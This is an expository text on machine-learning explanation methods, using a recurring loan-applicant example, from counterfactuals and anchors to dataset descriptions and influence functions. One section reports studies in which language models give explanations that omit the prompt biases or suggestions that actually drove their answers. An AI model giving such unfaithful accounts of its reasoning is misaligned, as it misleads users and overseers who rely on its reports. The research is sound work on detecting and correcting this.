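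The recommended distance can't be computed for Ana's lender, because it requires dividing by the median deviation of postcode, which is zero when 950 of the 1,000 past loans come from the favoured postcode. Wachter and colleagues also tried dividing by the standard deviation. If half of the past borrowers had low debt, a change of debt would then add 2 to the distance and a change of postcode would add 4.6. At the lender with 500 loans from each side of the postcode line, each change would add 2. Two identical models can therefore have different nearest counterfactuals because of their training data. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the spread of a feature in the data is not enough to put different features on a common scale. How rare a postcode is among borrowers has little to do with how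 hard it would be for Ana to move there.

### Several valid answers

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that counterfactuals are always true of the model because they report its actual outputs. LIME's surrogate only approximates those outputs. But a true counterfactual can still be selective. Low debt is sufficient to reverse Ana's refusal but not necessary, since a favoured postcode would also reverse it, and a lender could truthfully mention her debt while omitting her postcode. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce sufficient ones for single cases.

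One answer is to show several counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues search for k of them at once, c₁ to c_k, by minimising

(1/k)·Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k)·Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂·det(K)

The loss falls to zero once an output is safely past the threshold, so it does not push the search towards larger changes than necessary. The last term rewards variety using the determinant of K, a table whose entries are 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the entry for that pair. If we measure distance by counting changed features, Ana's "low debt" and "favoured postcode" are 2 apart and score 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89. "Low debt" paired with "low debt and favoured postcode" scores 0.75, and two copies of the same counterfactual score 0. Users can also restrict a feature's range or prevent the program from changing it.

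Barocas and colleagues note that if a lender shows enough counterfactuals, they will eventually reveal its model, and many firms want to keep their models secret. If the lender shows only a few, it decides what the applicant gets to know.

American credit law instead requires lenders to give refused applicants their principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all applicants or of those who just passed. Like feature attribution, this compares the applicant with a baseline. If the lender used Ana's Shapley values against all eight applicants, postcode would come first at −0.075. The lender need not state how much each factor would have to change, or even in which direction.

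European law is closer to the counterfactual approach. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. It also said that handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

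### Acting on a counterfactual

Suppose Ana can pay off her debt but can't afford to move. A program that forbids changes of postcode will give her the one counterfactual she can use. Even then, an action that changes one feature may also change others. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises his income but resets his length of employment, so he may miss the threshold even if he reaches the income given in the explanation. If he stays in his job and waits for a raise, both features increase, and a smaller raise is enough.

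In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) describe a lender that approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The usual counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval ($85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000). Karimi and colleagues prove that making only the changes listed in a counterfactual generally produces the counterfactual's feature values if and only if the changed features don't affect other features. They propose searching instead for the set of actions that requires the least effort, taking into account how those actions affect other features.

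This search needs a causal model of how the features affect each other, and lenders seldom have one. Wachter and colleagues avoided causal models because they are difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also had in mind a use that doesn't require a causal model. If the lender has recorded Ana's debt wrongly, she only needs to know that the entry affected the decision.

An action can also change a model's output without changing the real outcome it is meant to predict. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts they are unlikely to have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, which don't treat the infection. Their method recommends the easiest action that makes the desired real outcome likely enough, which in this example is vaccination.

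They compared the methods on four artificial or partly artificial datasets with known causal structure. On the three where such gaming was possible, ordinary counterfactuals left almost nobody better qualified. For programmers, these counterfactuals recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, such as adding more commits. Other models trained on the same data with similar accuracy were also unlikely to accept people who had followed this advice. The improvement-focused recommendations did much better but took more effort, such as earning a degree. The experiments assumed correct causal knowledge, so the results show the method's best case.

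Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that a refitted model may reject applicants who did what the old model required, if the recommended actions depend on or change features that do not cause the outcome. Suppose postcode only correlates with repayment. If many refused applicants move to the favoured postcode and repay no better than before, the correlation weakens in the new data. The next model may drop the postcode bonus, and Ana would be back at 0.5 after paying for the move.

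The better advice for Ana is therefore to reduce her debt, provided that lower debt actually makes repayment more likely. But the postcode counterfactual gives her grounds for a complaint. The 2022 paper on improvement treats contesting a decision and acting on it as separate goals, and recommends showing people additional counterfactuals to help them contest it. A program that discards every change Ana cannot make would discard the postcode counterfactual, which is her best evidence against the lender.

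### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME, proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule made of conditions that the input meets. Other inputs that meet them nearly always get the same output, whatever their other features. A rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same output as the original, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions. The program looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It adds one condition at a time and estimates precision by running the model on sampled inputs.

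If all eight applicants are equally common, the candidate rules for Ana's refusal are as follows.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 25% | 50% |
| High debt | 75% | 50% |
| Other postcode | 75% | 50% |
| High income and high debt | 50% | 25% |
| High income and other postcode | 50% | 25% |
| High debt and other postcode | 100% | 25% |

The anchor is "high debt and other postcode". It omits Ana's income because the lender refuses everyone with those two features, whatever their income. Her attribution with the all-zero baseline gave all the credit to income, but that attribution explains her lead over a weaker applicant, whereas the anchor lists what keeps her refused. Anchors can also keep words together, so a rule for a film review may require both "not" and "good" instead of dividing the effect between them.

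Ben's approval is a harder case. Suppose that 95% of applicants live in the favoured postcode, as in the lender's data, that half have a high income and half have low debt, and that income, debt and postcode are all independent. Then 97.5% of high earners get the loan, so "high income" passes the 95% test. It also covers more people than "high income and favoured postcode", so it becomes Ben's anchor. The exceptions to the rule are all high earners with high debt who live outside the favoured postcode, like Ana. High precision can therefore hide the fact that a rule's errors all fall on one small group.

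### Summaries of the whole model

An auditor who wants to know how a feature affects scores in general can use partial dependence. This method sets the feature to the same value for everyone in the data, keeps their other features unchanged and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. For the eight applicants, the average output is 0.4 with everyone outside the favoured postcode and 0.5 with everyone inside it. The difference of 0.1, like the equal-weight surrogate's coefficient for postcode, is an average that describes neither low earners nor high earners.

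When features are correlated, partial dependence includes predictions for combinations of feature values that almost no real person has. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoids most of these combinations. It divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each interval, it takes only the people whose values already lie there, changes those values from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the change in the model's output. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve.

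Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the share of people at each income who live in the favoured postcode equals that income, so it is 10% at an income of 0.1. The score's slope in income is 0.3 outside the favoured postcode and 0.5 inside it. Partial dependence uses the same half-and-half mix of postcodes at every income, so its curve is a straight line with slope 0.4. The ALE curve's slope increases from 0.3 to 0.5, because more people at high incomes live in the favoured postcode. Both curves rise by 0.4 in total. Averaging the scores of real applicants at each income would give a rise of 0.5, part of which is due to postcode.

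ALE results depend on how the user chooses the intervals, and each interval needs enough data. If two features are so closely correlated that one barely varies without the other, even a small change to one can produce an unrealistic applicant. The curve's total rise doesn't describe any one person's prospects, since the program measured each piece of the curve on different people.

A global surrogate imitates the complex model across the whole dataset. The equal-weight surrogate for the loan model makes the same decision as the original for all eight applicants, but it rewards low earners for a favoured postcode, which the original does not. Mothilal and colleagues warn that explanations from surrogates are not guaranteed to be faithful. The risk is greater when features are correlated. If all the high earners own cars and nobody else does, a surrogate that uses car ownership in place of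 income will agree with the model for every real applicant. Lakkaraju and Bastani used this kind of substitution to hide race and gender.

### Concepts

Pixel-based explanations are poorly suited to some questions, such as whether an image model uses stripes to recognise zebras, because no single pixel represents stripes. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept the user picks.

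The user collects images that show the concept and a set of random images. The network converts each image into activations, the numbers that one of its layers passes on to the next. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of the striped images from the others, and the direction that points most directly from the random side to the striped side is the concept vector v. For a given image, TCAV computes the gradient of the "zebra" output with respect to the activations and takes its product with v:

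S = ∇h(a)·v

Here a is the image's activations and h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra output. S is a directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the activations move towards "striped". For example, with two activations, if the gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), S is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, so more stripiness would raise the output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. A classifier can find a direction for almost any set of images, so TCAV repeats the procedure with different random sets and discards concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from those of random vectors.

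The score counts only the sign of each effect, so tiny and huge positive effects count equally. The vector v can also reflect other features that the concept examples share. If all the striped images show animals on grass, v will partly represent grass, and a high score could mean that the network recognises zebras by their background.

TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of. Sparse autoencoders, a later method, extract candidate concepts from the network itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once. Researchers call these directions "features", although they are not parts of the input. Another language model usually labels each direction based on the texts in which it is most active.

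Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such labels help to predict what a language model will do. They first collected puzzling behaviour from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a small program's output in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 attempts.

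A second language model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It was given the conversation, and in some runs it could also look up the 15 most active directions, with their labels, at chosen points in the text. The lookup did not improve its predictions for either of the two models under study. Two other methods that describe activations in words did not help either, nor did changing the predictor or the settings. All three kinds of tool had done well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something.

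This result applies to reading activations. The experiment did not let predictors alter them, because that might have come close to running the test itself. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour but almost never linked them. A list of active concepts does not show a concept's effect on the output, which TCAV's derivative is designed to measure.

### Reasons written by a language model

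Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model generates its explanation token by token, like any other text, and nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the computation that produced the answer. The explanation can easily sound plausible anyway, because the model has learned from human writing what good reasons look like. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is more likely to influence the answer, but it can still omit factors that affected the answer.

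Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it. They added biases to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for instance by making (A) the correct answer in every worked example. Across 13 sets of reasoning tasks, these biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers and rarely mentioned the biases.

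Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven much newer models and then tried to correct the fault through training. They gave the models factual questions together with outside information, such as a user's suggested answer. The models had to end each response with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". To test whether a suggestion had influenced the answer, the researchers removed it and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but repeated it at most once in the four new trials. They counted it as non-influential if the model had originally given a different answer, or if it repeated the suggested one at least three times. They excluded cases where the model repeated the suggested answer exactly twice.

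They scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of the non-influential ones.

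The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses and rewrites only the last line to agree with the removal test, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses, using user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table gives the results on user suggestions for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

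| Version of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not credited | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Told to credit only what changed its answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The shuffled version learned only the format of the last line, so CREDIT's gain must come from the evidence about influence. The version trained to admit influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there, but the admissions did not appear in the final answer that users see. Three other models of 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.85 and 0.90 after CREDIT.

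These figures are somewhat less impressive than they look. A crude rule that attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree would score 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own. A fairer test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where the crude rule is no better than chance. On that test, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77. This gain is smaller, but it matters because users can't tell from agreement alone whether the model has confirmed their guess or repeated it.

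The skill carried over only partly to new kinds of information. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.24 for hints in a question's metadata but by only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. Qwen3-8B trained on user suggestions alone got worse at crediting tool outputs, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. When the prompt contained two conflicting sources, the CREDIT models scored 0.75 to 0.79. All the main tests used questions with one short answer. A removal test also can't detect information that strengthens an answer without changing it.

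Karvonen and colleagues covered a wider range of causes by training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. This training improved predictions on new kinds of prompt and on planted hints. Training the models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, which is closer to what users ask for, gave mixed results.

Neither study claims that the models observe their own workings. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so CREDIT isn't strictly a post-hoc method, and its statements describe the retrained model. They can also contradict what the model wrote earlier. In 26% of the responses whose reasoning contained a draft of the last line, the final version disagreed with the draft, compared with 2% before training. For high-stakes decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information as well as reading its statement.

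## Explanations that describe the training data

The attributions, counterfactuals and rules for Ana's refusal all came from the lender's finished model. None of them would show her that only 50 of the 1,000 loans used to train the model came from outside the favoured postcode, but a dataset description would. A dataset description tells the people who use a model or live with its decisions what the training data contain, how they were collected and what is wrong with them. It is a global explanation, and a lender could write one before the model exists.

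### From datasheets to explanations for users

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) observed that machine learning had no standard way of documenting a dataset. They borrowed the datasheet from the electronics industry, where every component comes with one listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They argue that biases in data can spread through a system much as the effects of a faulty capacitor spread through a circuit. In one of their examples, three commercial programs that classified faces by gender were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

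A datasheet consists of written answers to several dozen questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under composition, for instance, the creators of a dataset state whether it is a sample of something larger, whether the sample is representative, and how they checked. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They want creators to read them all before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. They also oppose automating the answers, because creators would no longer have to think about them.

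Datasheets are mainly for dataset creators and for developers choosing a dataset. Anik adapted them for end users in his master's thesis at the University of Manitoba and called the result data-centric explanations (Anik, *Data-Centric Explanations*, 2020). He then published the work with his supervisor (Anik and Bunt, *Data-Centric Explanations*, 2021).

A full datasheet was too long, and parts of it were too technical. Anik picked the questions that seemed most relevant to users and sketched several ways of presenting the answers, including flowcharts and summaries. He kept the question-and-answer form because it let people in pilot tests go straight to the topics that interested them. The prototype has five categories. The table shows part of the explanation for an imagined program that advises judges on bail, based on records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a Florida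 county.

| Category | Question | Answer, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | How many instances are there? | Risk scores for 11,757 defendants, with about 80,000 criminal records |
| Collection | How were the data labelled? | Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high |
| Demographics | What is the gender distribution? | 79% men, 21% women |
| Recommended usage | Where should you not use the data? | For anything except estimating the risk of reoffending |
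| Potential issues | What errors are known? | Wrong names or birth dates led to mismatched criminal records; the error rate was 3.75% in a sample of 400 cases |
| General information | Did the individuals consent? | No, but the sheriff's office gave permission |

A careful reader can learn a good deal from these answers. For example, the labels are risk scores, not records of who later reoffended, so a model trained on them would learn to imitate earlier scores. But readers have to work this out themselves. The explanation also reports each demographic characteristic separately, so it doesn't show how many of the Asian defendants, who make up 0.5% of the data (about 59 people), were women.

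An earlier version had three more questions, which covered who created the dataset, who funded it and who maintains it. Anik and Bunt showed that version to 17 people, who rated each piece of information from 1 to 5 for understandability and for usefulness. If an item's median usefulness was below 3, Anik reworded it if people had also found it hard to understand, and otherwise dropped it. The participants understood the three questions but found them of little use, so he removed them.

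That may be the right choice for a loan applicant with no stake in the dataset's history. An auditor has more reason to care who paid for the data, and Gebru and colleagues included the question partly to reveal financial interests. Twelve of the 17 participants described themselves as technical, but only two were experts in machine learning and none took part as an auditor. The later version still identifies who collected the data and whether anyone has updated them.

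Anik and Bunt have since used the name "training dataset explanations". In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024), they compared the question-and-answer form with a narrative "Data Story" about an automated hiring system. They found that the form can affect how accurately people criticise the system.

### A dashboard with a quality score

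*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) presents a dashboard for healthcare workers trying to improve a diabetes model by editing its training data. The data contained eight features for each of 768 Pima women, all over 21. One version described only the data, another only the model, and a third both.

The data version has three panels. One, "Key insights", lists four findings about biased or extreme values, with percentages. Another shows each feature's distribution, average and any extreme values, and users can point at the graph to see how many patients it represents. This panel can reveal faults in the data that an average would not show. For example, the diabetes data contain an abnormal number of zeros, an impossible value for a living patient's blood pressure.

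A program can compute these panels directly from the data and update them whenever a user makes a change. It can't determine how the data was collected, information that Anik and Bunt's prototype includes and that several dashboard users asked for.

The third panel gives the dataset a single quality score. The dashboard rates the data as good if the score is above 80, moderate if it is from 50 to 80, and poor if it is below 50. The score accounts for problems such as outliers, redundant records, correlated features, class imbalance (far more examples of one outcome than of another), drift (a change in the data over time) and skewed distributions. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that each problem can have equal weight.

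One simple way to build such a score is to mark the data from 0 to 100 on each of the six problems, where 100 means no fault, and take the average:

Q = (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ + q₆) / 6

Suppose the only flaw in the data of Ana's lender is the skew in postcodes. An even split would include 500 loans from outside the favoured postcode, but the lender has 50, so we could give it 50/500, or 10 out of 100, for skew. The other five problems each score 100, so the average is 510/6 = 85 and the rating is "good". With no loans from outside the favoured postcode, the average would still be 83. When six problems have equal weight, no single fault can lower the rating to "moderate". Another lender that scores 75 on every problem would be rated "moderate", although its data might contain far more evidence about people like Ana.

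With equal weights, one fault can also count twice. A few enormous incomes are outliers and also skew the income distribution, so the same records lower two marks. Other faults don't lower any mark, because most of the listed problems concern the dataset itself and not its fit to the people the model will serve. The diabetes data could get full marks for outliers, redundancy and balance without including any men.

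A score can also improve without the evidence improving. The automatic corrections that Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest include SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer outcome by interpolating between real ones. A lender could use the same idea to turn its 50 loans from outside the favoured postcode into 950. Its mark for skew would rise from 10 to 100, but it would still have evidence from only 50 borrowers outside that postcode. Showing the six marks next to the average, and counting artificial records separately, would make both problems easier to notice.

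### Related documents and other meanings of the term

Dataset descriptions overlap with several other kinds of documentation, which differ in what they describe and whom they serve.

| Document | What it describes | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | The training data behind a model, in selected and simplified form | Users of the model and people affected by it |
| Datasheet | One dataset, in detail | Dataset creators and developers |
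| Model card | A trained model, including its intended uses and its performance for different groups | Developers and organisations choosing a model |
| Provenance record | Where individual data came from and how they have changed | Engineers and auditors |

If a lender's data misstates a past borrower's debt, a provenance record might show which computer system introduced the mistake, while a datasheet would give only the general error rate. Gebru and colleagues state that they did not design datasheets to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains, so a reader has to trust whoever filled them in.

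Later work has extended the datasheet or tried to grade it. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has separate fields for suitable and unsuitable uses, but asks only for known ones because a complete list would be impossible. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes awarding a datasheet 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. The EXMOS score grades the data, but this one grades the documentation, so a lender could earn the point by clearly stating a bad purpose. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that datasheets already cover maintenance but do not specifically address dataset security.

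The term "data-centric" has no settled meaning. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) applies it to methods that trace outputs to training examples. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) uses it for methods that explain how two datasets differ, some of which involve no trained model.

In *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (2021), Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues call LIME and SHAP data-centric. They contrast the two with counterfactuals that a logic solver derives from the model alone, which they describe as "invariant to properties of data". SHAP usually depends on data because it fills in absent features from a dataset. But its scores describe the features of an input, and Bhattacharya and colleagues put SHAP on the model-centric version of their dashboard.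 "Data-centric" can therefore refer to what an explanation describes or to what the method needs in order to run, and readers need to check which meaning a paper uses.

### The description Ana would see

In Anik and Bunt's format, the lender's description might look like this.

| Category | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | How many loans are in the data? | 1,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or not repaid |
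| Collection | Who is missing? | Everyone we refused, because they had no loan to repay |
| Demographics | Where did the borrowers live? | 950 in the favoured postcode and 50 elsewhere |
| Recommended usage | What are the data suitable for? | Scoring applicants from the favoured postcode |
| Recommended usage | What are they not suitable for? | Scoring other applicants without a further check |
| Potential issues | What is wrong with the data? | We have little evidence about borrowers from other postcodes |
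| General information | When did you make the loans? | Between 2019 and 2023 |

The answer about where the borrowers lived matters most for Ana. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n borrowers is 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). If 80% of borrowers in each group repaid, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points for the 950 in the favoured postcode and 11 points for the 50 outside it. The lender therefore knows much less about how reliably people outside the favoured postcode repay.

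The training data includes even fewer people who share all of Ana's features. If half of those 50 borrowers had a high income, and half of the high earners had high debt, only 12 or 13 were like her. The description doesn't give that number because it reports one characteristic at a time, like the bail example. A count of past borrowers with the same combination of features would be more useful to her.

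Even so, the description gives Ana grounds for a complaint. The lender advises against scoring people from other postcodes without a further check, so she can ask whether anyone did this check in her case, a question that no attribution or counterfactual would have prompted.

She can't learn from the description how much the model uses her postcode. If the lender had deleted the postcodes before training, the description could be identical, since the same people took out the same loans, but the formula would have no postcode term. Postcode can also affect the score when the data is balanced. The lender with 500 loans from each side of the line still has a formula that adds 0.2 for high earners in the favoured postcode. An imbalance in the data therefore doesn't measure a feature's effect on the score.

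The description doesn't show that the lender refused Ana because it had so few borrowers from her area, since the balanced lender would have refused her too. But she may well draw that conclusion from the figures 950 and 50. To find out how her postcode affected her score, she needs the model, or an attribution or counterfactual computed from it. *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) likewise suggests combining its descriptions with explanations of the decision process, which some participants had asked for.

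### Training data too large to list

The lender could print all its loans in a small booklet, but a large language model may learn from ten trillion tokens. A person reading 250 tokens a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read them all. Nobody can read such a dataset in full before describing it, so many of Gebru and colleagues' questions, such as whether it contains confidential or offensive material, have only approximate answers.

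The simplest substitute is a summary by source, such as 70% web pages, 15% computer code and 15% books and scientific papers. This is useful for broad questions; a user who sees that 1% of the text is in Welsh, for example, has reason to be careful with the model's Welsh. But "web pages" covers encyclopaedias, advertisements and forum arguments, and even an accurate summary may not show the proportions of each. A source's share of the stored text can also differ from its share of the training. If a developer repeats one source five times and uses everything else once, a source that makes up 1% of the text accounts for almost 5% of what the model processes.

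If the text collection, or corpus, is public, readers can search it with software. Babbar and colleagues recommend the methods of Elazar and colleagues, who in 2023 examined several large corpora for toxic language, the frequencies of word sequences, and contamination, meaning test questions that also occur in the training data. Readers can use search to answer their own questions instead of relying on the ones a developer chose to answer. For instance, a doctor could count how often a rare drug's name appears.

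A search for an exact phrase misses paraphrases and translations, so the information may still be in the training data when the search finds no matches. Even thousands of matches don't prove that the model learned it. Gebru and colleagues had good reasons to want people to write datasheets by hand, but at this scale programs have to supply most of the facts. People can still explain why they chose the sources and what they decided to filter out.

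Synthetic data, which a model or another program generates, are also difficult to describe. A datasheet records how creators acquired their data and who took part in collecting them. For text written by another language model, a useful record would include which model wrote it, what prompts the developer used and how much of the output the developer discarded. Even that record would be incomplete, because the text depends partly on the other model's training data, which may be undocumented.

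When a full account of the training data is impossible, comparing it with another dataset can help. Babbar and colleagues describe explaining how synthetic data differs from real data as a major application of their methods. One method picks out typical examples and shows which kinds are rarer in one dataset than in the other. For text, they use a language model to define understandable attributes, then compare the datasets on those attributes. A developer could then warn users that, for example, the synthetic medical questions in the training data are shorter and more polite than real patients' questions. The reliability of the warning would depend on how accurately the language model assessed each attribute.

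All of this requires access to the data, and many developers of leading models keep their training data secret. Some reasons for keeping data secret are also reasons to publish a description of it instead. The lender can't release its borrowers' files, but it can release the figures 950 and 50. Outsiders can't check those figures directly and can only look for conflicts between the description and the model's behaviour. If a language model reproduces whole chapters of a novel word for word, its training data almost certainly included that text, whether or not the developer's summary mentions books.

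## Explanations that point to training examples

The lender's dataset description tells Ana that few past borrowers lived outside the favoured postcode. It doesn't tell her which of the 1,000 loans her score of 0.5 depends on. Training data attribution addresses this question, and most of its methods base each example's score on the leave-one-out effect, the change in the output when a developer removes one training example and retrains the model. For an example z and an output f, the effect is

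f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters after training on all the data, and θ₋z for the parameters after training without z. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 22* (2024) illustrates this with an image model that labels a photograph "dog" with 82% confidence, or with 79% if one picture is missing from the training data. The leave-one-out effect of that picture is −3 percentage points, so its contribution is +3.

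An even simpler model always predicts the mean of its training data. Trained on 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, it predicts 10. Without the 30 it predicts 5, and without the 8 it predicts 10.5.

### Influence and similarity

People often look for the training examples behind an output by searching for ones that resemble it, such as an image's nearest neighbours or documents that share words with a chatbot's answer. The examples that most resemble an output are not always the ones that influenced it most. In the mean model, 8 is the training number closest to the prediction and 30 is the furthest away, but removing the 30 changes the prediction ten times as much as removing the 8.

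Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found a similar gap in image models. They trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each, and chose a photograph of a fish that both models labelled correctly. One model compared images pixel by pixel. Its most influential training pictures were those with pixels similar to the photograph's, and similar fish mostly helped while similar dogs mostly hurt. The other was an Inception neural network in which only the last layer was trained. Influence in this model depended much less on pixel similarity, and some of the most helpful pictures were of dogs that looked nothing like the fish. Presumably these pictures helped the network learn the boundary between the two classes.

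*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out a weakness of the leave-one-out effect. If the training data contain two copies of a poem, removing either one may change nothing because the model can still learn the poem from the other. Both copies then get a score near zero, although the model could not recite the poem if both were removed.

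### Deriving the influence function

Computing every leave-one-out effect for Ana would take 1,000 training runs, and a language model would need millions. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimate the effects without retraining.

The derivation starts by giving z an adjustable weight. Each of the n training examples normally has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. If we add ε to the weight of z, the best parameters become

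θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n)·Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε·L(z, θ)

where L is the loss on one example. At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = −1/n, z has no weight left, which amounts to removing it.

Next, we need to know how far the parameters move when ε is tiny. At the lowest point of the loss, the gradient is zero. Adding weight to z disturbs this balance by ε·∇L(z, θ), where ∇ denotes a gradient, and the parameters move by some small amount Δ until the total is zero again. Moving by Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by about H·Δ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. So

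H·Δ + ε·∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, as a measure of how strongly the other examples resist a change in the parameters. Δ is small in directions where the average loss rises steeply, but one example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

The last step carries the shift in the parameters over to the output. We multiply Δ by the output's own gradient and set ε to −1/n:

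f(θ₋z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n)·∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The raised T means that we multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results.

For the mean model, the loss on a training number z is (θ − z)², and the output is θ itself. At θ = 10, the gradient of the loss on 30 is 2 × (10 − 30) = −40, the Hessian is 2 and the output's gradient is 1. The estimated effect of removing the 30 is therefore (1/5) × (1/2) × (−40) = −4. This estimate puts the new mean at 6, but the true new mean is 5.

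The formula underestimates the change because it approximates a curve with a straight line. When the 30 is given extra weight ε, the model's exact prediction is (10 + 30ε)/(1 + ε). The slope of this curve at ε = 0 is 20, so the tangent line there gives a prediction of 6 at ε = −0.2, while the exact prediction is 5. For a mean of n numbers, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, which is 25% more with five numbers but only 0.1% more with 1,000.

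Adding up the estimates for a group can produce a larger error. The formula predicts a change of +0.4 from removing the 8. Adding this to the −4 for the 30 gives a total change of −3.6 and a predicted mean of 6.4, but the mean of the three remaining numbers is 4. In this model the error depends on the fraction of the data removed, so a larger dataset would not reduce the error when two fifths of it is removed.

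The step from parameters to output can add another error if the output is a curved function of the parameters. Suppose the output is the squared loss on a test value of 6, which falls from 16 to 1 when the model's prediction changes from 10 to 5. The formula gives a drop of 32, which would make the loss −16, but a squared loss can't be negative.

### Signs and assumptions

Sign conventions for influence scores differ between papers. The formula above gives the effect of removing a training example. Koh and Liang's own score gives the effect of adding weight to the example on the loss for a test example, so a positive score means that the training example made the model worse on that test example. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the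 training example. The meaning of a score's sign therefore depends on whether the score describes adding or removing an example, and whether it measures loss, which should be low, or confidence.

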